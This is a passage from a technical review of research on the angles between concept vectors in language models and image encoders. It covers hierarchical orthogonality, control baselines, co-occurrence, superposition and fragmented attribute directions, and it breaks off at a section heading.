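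Nested word lists do satisfy it. For example, suppose six words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. The "child" category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the "parent" contains these three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the dot product of child and parent is 3 × (1/3 × 1/6) = 1/6, and the parent's squared length is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. The step from parent to child is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent. This depends on using averages. In one example, the critics used sums, which would make the same two numbers 3 and 6, so the step would not be orthogonal. But the theory sets each vector's length so that its dot product with every member equals its own squared length, which is true here of the average but not the sum.

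Real word vectors are not exactly orthogonal, since Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. Whitened random vectors are close enough to orthogonal to give nearly the same result. The calculation requires word vectors that are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, which may be why whitening matters so much in the experiment.

The critics also objected that joy and sadness appeared orthogonal even though they are opposites. One of the paper's authors answered that the plot behind this claim did not use a vector for joy. Calculated from the critics' word lists, the sadness and joy vectors have a cosine of 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees. The angle between sadness and the change from joy to sadness is 47 degrees, so the parent-child relation fails, as it should for two concepts that are not parent and child. The theory treats the change from joy to sadness and the change from sadness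 to joy as opposites, but it doesn't predict that the sadness and joy vectors point in opposite directions. The sadness vector separates sad words from all others, so "delight" and "sandwich" should both score zero on it.

### Splitting the words

One of the paper's authors accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper added the random parents and shuffled vectors. When Park and colleagues estimated vectors from every word in each category, the shuffled vectors also had cosines near 0, as the calculation for nested lists predicts. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The real vectors stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. Since random vectors in so many dimensions rarely have a cosine that far from 0, they conclude that the real right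 angles reflect meaning. They found the same pattern for the right angles between successive steps in a chain, such as animal to mammal and mammal to dog.

We can calculate where the −0.2 comes from. Suppose the parent has N words, the child has n of them, and each sample keeps a fraction f. With random word vectors and plain averages, the expected dot product of child and parent is d/N, where d is the number of dimensions, and the parent's squared length is d/(fN). The second number is larger because all the noise in the parent's average counts towards its own length, but the child's average contains only part of that noise. The cosine between the parent and the step to the child is then about

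$$-\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{N/n+1-2f}}.$$

With f = 0.7, this is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 when it has four times as many. Sampling noise alone would therefore produce the shuffled result.

This effect is weaker for the real vectors because the words in a real category share a direction. Averaging preserves that direction and reduces the noise. The split is therefore evidence against the claim that Gemma's categories behave like random groups of words.

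But the comparison with shuffled vectors doesn't test whether Gemma has learned which categories belong together. Suppose we pool mammals, vehicles, kitchenware and emotions into one invented parent. Each category has 100 words, the four category directions are orthogonal, and each direction accounts for 5% of the squared length of its words' vectors. After the 70% split, the cosine between this parent and the step to any of its children would be about −0.04, compared with −0.16 for shuffled vectors of the same sizes. The invented hierarchy would pass almost as well as a real one. A stronger control would keep the real categories intact and shuffle which parent they belong to.

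Similarities between siblings are better evidence of a hierarchy. In Gemma, categories that are close together in WordNet, such as two kinds of animal, have similar vectors. Shuffling the vectors leaves parents and children similar, because they share words, but makes siblings nearly orthogonal. Nested word lists can't explain why siblings are similar in the real vectors, since mammals and birds have hardly any words in common. Gemma must have learned this similarity from text, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces it to how often words appear near each other. The similarity supports the idea that mammal and bird share an animal component, but not that the rest of each vector is exactly orthogonal to that component.

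### What remains of the simplex

The revised controls don't test the simplex. Park and colleagues illustrate the simplex by projecting Gemma's vocabulary onto the space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish, and again with reptile added. Words from each category cluster near their own corner, and most other words stay near the origin. The critics' random categories produced the same pattern.

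They do so because the words that define each corner are also plotted. The average of 100 random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a length of about √(2048/100), or 4.5. Each of the 100 words contributed to that average, so each has a projection of about 4.5 onto the average's direction, with a scatter of about 1. The projections of all other words scatter around 0. Three such groups therefore form three clearly separated clusters at the corners of a nearly regular triangle.

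Real categories should give larger triangles. If 5% of the squared length of each word's vector lies along a shared direction, the average of 100 word vectors has a length of about 11 instead of 4.5. This fits what a reader found when repeating the critics' test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random groups also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of the simplex, but not its shape, can therefore distinguish real categories from random ones.

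The held-out test answers part of this objection. Its words were not used to define the category vectors, so the corners do correspond to something in the model. But the corners were very likely to form a simplex anyway. The author defended the result differently, saying that its contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which polytopes follow by definition. He also acknowledged that the words in the plots are somewhat scattered around the corners where they should be under the theory. None of these experiments tests whether the edges are equal, which would be the more substantial claim.

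### Eight languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied both of Park and colleagues' methods to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between single-token translations. Most pairs had a consistent direction, but it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

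Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can produce this result, so they concentrate on the exceptions. The calculation for English, French, German and Spanish extends to all eight languages and gives a baseline. Of the 378 pairs of directions, 168 share a language. If the eight language vectors were unrelated and equally long, those pairs would have cosines with an absolute value of one half, and the other 210 would have cosines of 0. The evidence lies in departures from this pattern. The 28 directions are differences between only eight points, so up to sampling error they span at most seven dimensions and are far from 28 independent tests.

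The departures follow known relationships between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French texts from Spanish ones, although it comes from neither language. This is hard to attribute to whitening, but shared spelling may explain some of it. Related languages have many written words in common, and a token that is a word in both Spanish and Portuguese has only one unembedding vector, which contributes to both languages. Marinov and colleagues argue that the consistency across languages and models makes purely lexical artefacts unlikely.

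They also report that the four Germanic languages form a three-dimensional simplex, nearly orthogonal to a direction for the whole family. Both results need the same controls as the animal categories. Closely related languages lie nearer to each other, which is more interesting because it is evidence against a regular simplex.

Adding a language direction changed the log-odds of many words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. A small angle between two language directions may therefore help predict where steering one language will affect another's word scores, but it is weaker evidence about the effect on a whole generated passage.

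### Hierarchies inside the network

These measurements cover only single tokens in the final layer, so they leave out multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" and all earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models. They used places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, and kept only facts that each model had already learned.

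Their method starts with a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of". They take the model's internal state at the last token of "Tokyo" (the child) in an earlier layer and the average state over the tokens of "Japan" (the parent) in a later layer. The derivative of the network between these two states gives its best linear approximation around each example. They average these approximations to get one linear map from child to parent for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy. They then run the map backwards from the parent's state and average the results over many children to get a direction in the earlier layer for "part of Japan".

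To find a new child's parent, they chose the direction with the largest dot product with the child's state. They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa. To steer the model, they subtracted the original parent's direction and added a different parent's. They counted this as a success if the new parent became more probable than the original. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five subject areas.

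| Source of the direction | Correct parents | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's states | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Child-to-parent map | 75% | 56% |

The map did better than the classifier, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test examples. Plain averages did worst. Angle studies often use these averages or close variants, so the angles they measure may be weak evidence about the directions the model uses to compute a parent.

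Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Shuffling the parents' names within the same subject area and level reduced accuracy from 74–84% to below 2% across the four models, so the directions do more than distinguish general concepts from specific ones. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with random directions of the same length succeeded in only 0.14% of cases.

In some models, the directions described a hierarchy accurately but had little influence on the next word. On a set of examples that all four models knew, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but steering succeeded for only 12%. For research topics, steering succeeded in less than a fifth of cases in every model.

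Sakata and colleagues found that the information relevant to behaviour occupies relatively few dimensions, and that each subject area has its own subspace with a similar internal arrangement. This extends the evidence for linear hierarchies well beyond the vocabulary. However, they scale every direction to length 1, which removes the lengths that hierarchical orthogonality depends on, so their results don't add evidence for right angles between parent and child concepts.

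Their edits come closer to testing its consequences. They changed only a child's direct parent and checked the model's predictions about higher levels. For example, moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Asia, while moving it to France should put it in Europe. The edits often had these effects, although success varied between subject areas and models. This result is expected if the vectors for Japan and China both contain the vector for Asia and the difference between them is orthogonal to it. However, an edit in an early layer could have the same effect without orthogonality, because later layers can compute the city's continent from "France".

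## How far correlations in the data explain the angles

After the controls on Gemma's categories, words for related kinds of thing still had similar vectors, which neither nested word lists nor chance explains. Patterns in the training text are the obvious candidate explanation. Some researchers have compared the angles in trained models with correlations measured elsewhere, for example in people's ratings of words. Others have trained small models on data with known correlations, which also shows how much the angles depend on a model's size and task.

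### Ratings of 360 words

The most direct comparison in language models comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. For 32 of these scales, they built an axis in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B by running ten pairs of antonyms per scale through short prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaging the differences between the models' internal states for the two words in each pair.

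The positions of the 360 words along these axes correlate with people's ratings, from just over 0.3 on the weakest scale to over 0.8 on the strongest. Two axes also tend to have a large cosine when people's ratings on the two scales correlate strongly. Kozlowski and Boutyline did not use the ratings to build the axes, so the method does not guarantee this result.

They present the relationship as scatter plots, without a coefficient or a slope. Their earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), used 28 axes in Gemma 3 12B's embedding matrix, which holds the vector the model looks up for each input token. The cosines between axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between ratings.

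The correlation null requires each cosine to equal the corresponding correlation, which is a stronger condition than predicting it. If every cosine were 0.3 times the correlation between ratings, the cosines would predict the correlations perfectly, but two scales with a correlation of 0.7 would have axes 78 degrees apart instead of 46. Many of Gemma's cosines are below 0.05 and many others are between 0.1 and 0.3, generally smaller than the correlations in the survey.

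The Llama results allow a rougher check of whether each cosine equals the corresponding correlation. If it did, a principal component analysis of the cosines would give the same result as one of the correlations. In the survey, the first three components explain most of the variation across the 32 scales. The first three components of the axes explain just over 45% in the 3B model and just over 33% in the 70B model, so the cosines do not match the correlations in at least the larger model.

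The result does not fit orthogonality either, because three components of 32 orthogonal axes would explain only 9.4%. If the axes are equally long, a share of 45% requires a root-mean-square cosine between them of at least 0.22, and a share of 33% requires at least 0.15. Random directions in these models would typically have cosines below 0.02.

### Why the cosines are smaller than the correlations

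Noise in the axes is one possible reason. Suppose two axes are estimated as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1), where the last two coordinates are estimation errors. Their cosine is 0.3, half of what it would be without the errors. If words vary equally along the first two coordinates and not at all along the last two, the errors do not affect the words' positions along the two axes, which still have a correlation of 0.6.

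*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives the same explanation for why the ordinary cosine predicts probe transfer poorly. In its simulations, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1% of the variation in transfer, while the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95%. In Llama, too, the words' positions are more strongly related than the axes, and the first three components of the positions explain over 70% of their variation.

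However, the positions could correlate even if the axes were orthogonal and free of error, because kind things are often beautiful. The antonyms "kind" and "cruel" also differ in goodness, as do "beautiful" and "ugly", so part of the cosine between these axes may come from a shared good–bad component in the words' meanings, which also affects how people rate them. That would be a real overlap in the model, but it would not be evidence that the model learned it from how often kind things are described as beautiful.

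The overlaps affect the model's answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one axis to the internal state wherever a word such as "piano" appeared in a prompt, then asked whether the model associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". Steering "piano" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it soft, and across pairs of axes this spillover grew with the cosine between them. Many later layers process the changed state before the model answers, so the spillover is evidence beyond the cosine itself, whereas the effect of Park and colleagues' final-layer steering follows directly from the angle. The spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect along the intended axis. The larger model seems harder to steer in general, rather than better at keeping the concepts apart.

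Kozlowski and colleagues also whitened the embeddings, which lowered the average correlation between the words' positions and their ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlaps between axes carry meaning and that whitening removes some of it. But amplified noise could also explain the drop, because whitening stretches the coordinates along which words hardly vary, including any noise in them.

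### A taxonomy from word counts

People's ratings are only a stand-in for what a model sees in training. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart start from the text itself in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. They measure co-occurrence by

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

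which is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as chance would suggest, and positive when they do so more often. In an idealized version of word2vec, the dot products between word vectors reproduce this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

Nava and Wyart counted words in the English Wikipedia and found that the average of M falls as two words get further apart in WordNet's tree. They fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between the words. It gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

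For example, the organism tree divides into plants (flower and tree) and animals (bird and fish). The table of dot products between these four words has f(0) on the diagonal, f(2) for siblings and f(4) for the other pairs. The table's eigenvectors are the patterns along which the word vectors vary, and each eigenvalue measures how much they vary along that pattern.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Value |
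|---|---|---|
| All four words alike | f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4) | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits because siblings such as bird and fish are on the same side of it, so their similarity adds to the variation along it. The same similarity reduces the variation along the split between bird and fish. Including the words "plant" and "animal" raises the value for the broad split to 2.71 and leaves the finer ones at 1.80. Nava and Wyart prove that the broad splits come first in any balanced binary tree, provided that M is positive and decreases with distance.

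Nava and Wyart tested this on real words by sampling trees of 15 words from WordNet and comparing the leading patterns with the predicted ones. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions better than they did after the words were shuffled, even when words were shuffled only within a tree. The Gemma result is more informative because the word2vec-style vectors, which they computed directly from the Wikipedia counts, mainly test whether those counts follow the tree closely enough.

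The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Word counts therefore explain the vocabulary vectors better than the states a model computes from its input. Even for the vocabulary, the evidence is only that Gemma's vectors resemble counts from one corpus. Training language models on texts with different co-occurrence patterns would be a stronger test.

### Approximate right angles between parent and child

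The same model approximately reproduces hierarchical orthogonality. Suppose the parent, the animal vector, is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and its child is the vector for "bird". With the fitted values of f, the dot product of child and parent is 0.90 and the parent's squared length is 0.95. The vector from parent to child is therefore at about 92.5 degrees to the parent. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' estimator to vectors built from the fitted curve and found the same pattern as in Gemma, with cosines close to zero.

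This shows that hierarchical orthogonality does not require a model to keep the odds of bird over fish unchanged when it is steered towards animal. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence causes the orthogonality. If we use the vector for the single word "animal" as the parent, the angle in the example is 127 degrees instead of 92.5. Getting an angle near 90 degrees depends on including the child's words in the parent's average, which has the same effect on random vectors. Nava and Wyart's comparison with randomly chosen parents removes this overlap, so it can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of the overlap. The order of the splits is better evidence for their theory because it concerns vectors of single words.

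### Which concept includes the other

Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "bird" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "bird". So it can show that two concepts are related, but not directly which one includes the other. Mathematics is a good place to test this because its definitions determine which concept includes the other. Every ring is a group under addition, but not every group is the additive group of a ring.

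Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, collected up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts and computed mean-difference directions in four language models. He then did the same with simple statistics of the texts' words. The further apart two structures were in the graph of inclusions, the lower texts about one scored on the other's direction. This trend disappeared once he removed what the word statistics predicted.

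The directions could not be used to tell which structure included the other. If they could, a text about the narrower structure should score higher on the broader structure's direction than the reverse, but this held for only 54% to 59% of pairs, which is consistent with chance. The models did have this information, because a probe trained on statements of the form "x is a c" ranked true statements above near misses, such as the claim that a non-commutative group is commutative, about 85% of the time in a 7B model and 98% in a 32B model. The same probe trained on word counts did little better than chance at best. In this case, word statistics explain everything Gangloff could find in the angles between concept directions, but the angles omit part of what the model represents.

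He also found that hierarchical orthogonality does not hold for these concepts, even with Park and colleagues' estimator. This may be because he collected separate texts for each concept, so examples of a narrower structure are not automatically examples of the broader one. His concepts also differ from Park and colleagues' in that most have multi-token names and he defined them by whole texts.

### Storing more features than dimensions

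Word counts explain which concepts should be close together, but a model also has a limited number of dimensions. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 using small *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The features in their experiments were mostly rare and independent. Overlap between features acted as noise, and the networks learned to spread the directions apart, often into regular polytopes or *antipodal pairs*, which point in opposite directions.

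In Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the same kind of autoencoder learns from real text. If feature i has strength f_i and direction w_i, the network reconstructs it as

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b_i is a learned constant. The sum is the *interference* from other features.

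Suppose two features have to share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, the reconstructions before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both are correct. If both features are present, they cancel and the network can't reconstruct either. Antipodal pairs therefore suit features that rarely occur together.

When two features usually occur together, the network can give both the direction 0.71. Each reconstruction is then half the sum of the two strengths, which is correct when both are present or both are absent. Prieto and colleagues call this interference *constructive* because it helps the reconstruction. The solution also has smaller weights, with a total squared length of 1 instead of 2. They find this solution most often when the network has few dimensions for its features or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on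 large weights.

### The same correlation, different angles

The two-feature example contradicts the correlation null in the network's own coordinates. With one hidden dimension, the best autoencoder without the ReLU puts two features of equal variance at an angle of 0 degrees for any positive correlation, whether 0.1 or 0.9. With a second dimension, the network can reconstruct both features perfectly at 90 degrees.

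Prieto and colleagues show a gentler version of this with 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those between months. An autoencoder without a ReLU keeps the components with the most variance. If these are the smoothest waves around the cycle, we can calculate the angle between neighbouring features:

| Dimensions | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30° |
| 4 | 47° |
| 6 | 63° |
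| 12 | 90° |

The correlation between neighbours is the same in every row, so its arccosine can match at most one of these angles. With a ReLU, the features also formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions. They formed antipodal pairs with six to ten dimensions, and were all orthogonal with 12.

For real text, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker unless training included weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near the months it occurs with. "December" therefore helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions from all 12 months together nearly cancelled.

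The angles depend on how frequent a word is as well as on the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal before Roman numerals did. Rarer words continued to depend on their context. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" on its own, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing it. Clusters and right angles can therefore exist in the same network, and a right angle between two concepts doesn't show that they were unrelated in the training data.

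These autoencoders ignore word order and have a single layer before the bottleneck, so they show that correlations can shape the angles, but not that they do so in a language model. Some evidence from full-sized models is consistent with this effect. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features which are active together lie close together, far more than they would in a random arrangement. Features for mathematics and code, for example, form their own region.

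### Different starting points, same arrangement

If correlations determine the geometry, networks that start from different random weights should reach the same arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that receive evidence for several classes and pick the one with the most. They compared the cosines between class directions in 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data:

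- With independent inputs, the arrangement varied widely from one network to another.
- When inputs for particular pairs of classes tended to be active together, the arrangement varied less.
- When every class tended to be active with its neighbours in a cycle, the arrangements were almost identical.

The researchers changed only the correlations, so this is a controlled experiment. It shows that correlations can determine the angles, but not that the angles equal arccos r. In the paired condition, the two classes that were often active together ended up at right angles, whereas the null predicts an acute angle for a positive correlation. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that features take the directions that interfere least with other features active at the same time. In Prieto and colleagues' tightest autoencoders, however, the same kind of correlation pulled features together. The effect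 of a correlation thus depends on what the network has to do with the features and how much room it has to represent them.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers. They trained five vision transformers on each of four datasets, with varying numbers of dimensions before the final layer. The tables of cosines between class vectors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across training runs, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. (Such a figure is informative only if it leaves out each vector's cosine with itself, which is always 1.)

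Correlated labels can't explain that pattern. In CIFAR-10, one of the datasets, every picture has exactly one of ten equally common labels, so the null and neural collapse both predict the same angle for every pair of classes. If cat and dog are consistently closer than other pairs, something in the pictures must cause it.

### Regular shapes without correlated features

Some regular arrangements don't need correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. The network's vectors for the cities still formed a map, and probes trained on some cities located the others accurately. The network needed the cities' coordinates to do the task, and Prieto and colleagues explain the circles in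 networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) in the same way.

A related theory separates the influence of the inputs from that of the task. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider red and blue squares and circles, with all four combinations equally common. They ask how closely the step from circle to square among red shapes matches the same step among blue ones. For a linear network with two layers, they prove that the cosine between these steps ends up at

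$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here ν_x is the variation in how shape and colour combine in the inputs, divided by the variation due to shape alone. The same ratio for the training targets is ν_y. If the two steps are unrelated in the inputs (ν_x = 1) and ν_y is 0.25, the final cosine is 1/3, or an angle of about 71 degrees. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and the steps become parallel whatever the images look like.

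In ReLU networks, input geometry matters more and target geometry matters less. Since shape and colour are uncorrelated here, two datasets with the same label correlations can still lead to different concept directions. However, the formula doesn't predict the angle between shape and colour, because Yang and colleagues assume a symmetry that makes the average steps for these two concepts orthogonal.

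### What to expect from image encoders

If data statistics shape the angles, image encoders should resemble language models where pictures and text have similar structure. Dogs and cats are close in WordNet, their names occur together in text, and they look alike, so both kinds of model should place them near each other. Whales should be closer to fish in an encoder trained only on images, because of their shape and surroundings, whereas text also links them to other mammals.

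Parent and child concepts should differ more between text and images. The word "animal" has its own neighbouring words in text, but every photograph of an animal shows a particular kind of animal. Birds and fish often appear in the same paragraph but seldom in the same photograph, so an image encoder would have to learn their similarity from how they look. Scales such as kind–cruel have no consistent appearance, so training an encoder without captions should do little to align that axis with beautiful–ugly, whereas CLIP could learn the connection from its captions.

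Things that often appear in the same scene are the clearest case for co-occurrence in images. When DINO matches two crops of the same picture, one may show a cow and the other only the grass around it. That should pull the directions for cow and grass together, as happens with correlated attributes in some image models. An encoder with enough dimensions could still keep them at right angles, so a more reliable prediction is that the angle will be smaller when the encoder is trained on cows in fields than when the same encoder is trained on cows against many backgrounds.

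## Attribute directions in image encoders

The angle between two concepts is well defined only if each concept has a single direction, which is harder to achieve with images than with text. The word "three" appears in both "three fingers" and "the digit three", but a photograph of three raised fingers looks nothing like a handwritten 3. An image encoder could therefore learn one direction for going from two fingers to three and another for going from the digit 2 to the digit 3.

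In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for such separate directions in 46 image encoders, including supervised classifiers and versions of DINO, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. They studied ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and dog to horse, and grouped the images for each change by visual setting. The settings for two to three were dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

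### Testing for a shared direction

A photograph of a dirty kitchen rarely has an exact clean counterpart, so Sonthalia and colleagues built approximate pairs. Within each setting, they matched every clean image with a dirty one to minimize the total distance between paired embeddings. They calculated the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference of the other pairs, much as Park and colleagues did with word pairs. The mean of these cosines is the setting's *direction consistency*. To compare two settings, they calculated the cosines between the average difference from one and the individual differences from the other. As a baseline, they replaced the tested pairs with random pairs of images.

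Within a setting, direction consistency was above the baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Between settings, it was above the baseline in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern *fragmented linearity*. The results varied widely between concepts:

| Change | Images per group | Tests between settings above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | about 151 | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 74 | 94.6% |
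| Foggy to sunny | 30 | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 30 | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100 | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 30 | 18.3% |

A horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and both faces and hands wrinkle with age. Three dots and a handwritten 3 share no such visual cue. Small samples make a shared direction harder to detect, but they can't explain the two-to-three result, because that comparison had more images per group than foggy-to-sunny.

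Matching can make the individual differences agree more, but it can't change their average, because every image is used once and the average is always the difference between the two group means. Suppose the images in one group lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and those in the other lie at 1 and 3. Pairing neighbours gives differences of 1 and 1, and the other pairing gives 3 and −1, but both average 1. If matching halved the squared distances between paired images, two samples of 30 from the same population would have a direction consistency of about 0.13. The baseline pairs are unmatched, so matching may account for part of the 99.1%. It can't account for most of the strong results, such as values of 0.45 to 0.59 for two to three in a supervised vision transformer, and it doesn't bias the comparisons between settings.

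### How far apart the directions are

A shared direction can be statistically detectable but weak. For the change from two to three, a CLIP model passed all 12 comparisons between settings, but its consistencies were only 0.08 to 0.29. The supervised transformer failed 8 of the 12 comparisons.

Differences between individual images lower all of these numbers, including those within a setting. Dividing the consistency between two settings by the consistency within the tested setting removes most of this effect, and gives a rough estimate of the angle between the two average directions. Applied to the values that Sonthalia and colleagues report for five models, this gives:

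| Model | Two to three: dots and fingers | Two to three: dots and spheres | Clean to dirty: kitchens and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 86° | 84° | not detected |
| DINOv3 | 79° | 76° | 70° |
| MAE | not detected | 59° | 28° |
| CLIP | 81° | 66° | 65° |
| SigLIP | 71° | 45° | 64° |

The average direction can be estimated from either setting, and where both estimates are available, they agree to within about two degrees. So even in CLIP, the step from two to three dots is almost at a right angle to the step from two to three fingers.

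Captions may help SigLIP and CLIP, because a caption can contain the word "three" whatever the picture looks like. But the models also differ in size and training data, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause. MAE, which learns without captions, has the most similar directions for dirty kitchens and dirty rooms. It may respond to a visual cue they share, such as clutter, or its embeddings may vary mainly along a few axes, so that many unrelated changes line up. The random pairs can't rule out the second explanation, because their differences point both ways and average to about zero. A stricter control would test the clean-to-dirty direction on unrelated changes, such as foggy to sunny.

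Models with more consistent directions within settings also had more consistent directions between settings, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.89 depending on the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a gradual convergence towards shared directions. But an encoder whose embeddings vary less between similar images would score higher on both consistency measures even if the angle between settings stayed the same. The angles in the table are better evidence because they differ between models.

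A direction from one setting can also serve as a classifier in another. This worked better in models with higher consistency between settings, as expected, since both results depend on how far the second setting's images move along the first setting's direction.

### Several directions give several angles

Suppose an encoder represents the step from two to three as (1, 0) for dots and (0, 1) for fingers, and the step from dark to bright as (1, 0) for both. The angle between number and brightness is then 0 degrees for dots and 90 degrees for fingers. Pooling equally many pictures of dots and fingers gives a number direction of (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from brightness and matches the number direction in neither setting. With three times as many pictures of dots as of fingers, the pooled direction becomes (3, 1) and the angle falls to 18 degrees. The angle between two concepts can therefore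 depend on the mix of pictures, even if the concepts' labels are uncorrelated in every setting.

Pooling can also make concepts look closer to orthogonal than they are. If an attribute has four orthogonal directions of equal length, one for each setting, their average has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them. A brightness direction that coincided with one of the four would be 60 degrees from the pooled direction, and with more settings the angle would approach 90 degrees. A right angle between two attributes is more convincing if researchers also show that each attribute has the same direction in different settings.

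### Attributes on a balanced grid

Uselis and colleagues' theory predicts that if a model generalizes compositionally, its directions for different attributes will be at right angles. They measured the angles between attribute directions in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, using three image collections that contain every combination of the chosen attribute values. PUG-Animal, for example, shows 68 computer-generated characters against 64 backgrounds, in three sizes and three textures, which makes 39,168 images. The other two, dSprites and MPI3D, vary six and seven attributes of simple scenes, such as an object's shape, colour and position.

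The vector for each value, such as a grass texture, was the average embedding of all images with that value minus the average for the whole attribute. The mean absolute cosine between these vectors was 0.09 to 0.12 for values of different attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same attribute. In an untrained network, the mean for values of different attributes was 0.32.

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the attributes are close to orthogonal, but random directions in 768 dimensions are even closer, with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.03. We would expect values of 0.09 to 0.12 by chance in roughly 45 to 80 dimensions, and 0.32 in six or seven. Training may therefore reduce the cosines by making the embeddings vary in more dimensions, without arranging particular attributes at right angles. Random directions with the same covariance as each model's embeddings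 would be a better baseline than an untrained network.

The cosines within an attribute are higher partly because subtracting the average makes the vectors point away from each other when an attribute has few values. Several attributes in these collections have only two or three values, so this effect alone would produce some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.1.

The gap is much smaller on ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each labelled with an adjective and a noun. Uselis and colleagues used its 80 most common adjectives and 80 most common nouns, and with that many values, centring hardly changes the cosines. In one CLIP model, the mean absolute cosine was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives, and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

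In the three complete grids, the labels for different attributes are uncorrelated, so the correlation null and the theory of compositional generalization both predict angles of 90 degrees, and these measurements can't distinguish between them. The balanced labels don't guarantee 90-degree angles, though, because Uselis and colleagues measured the angles in each model's own coordinates, without whitening. The untrained network had much larger cosines on the same images.

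DINO uses no captions and has no named outputs, yet its attribute directions are about as close to orthogonal as those of CLIP and SigLIP. An encoder therefore doesn't need to score images against text to have attribute directions at these angles.

### Adding up attributes

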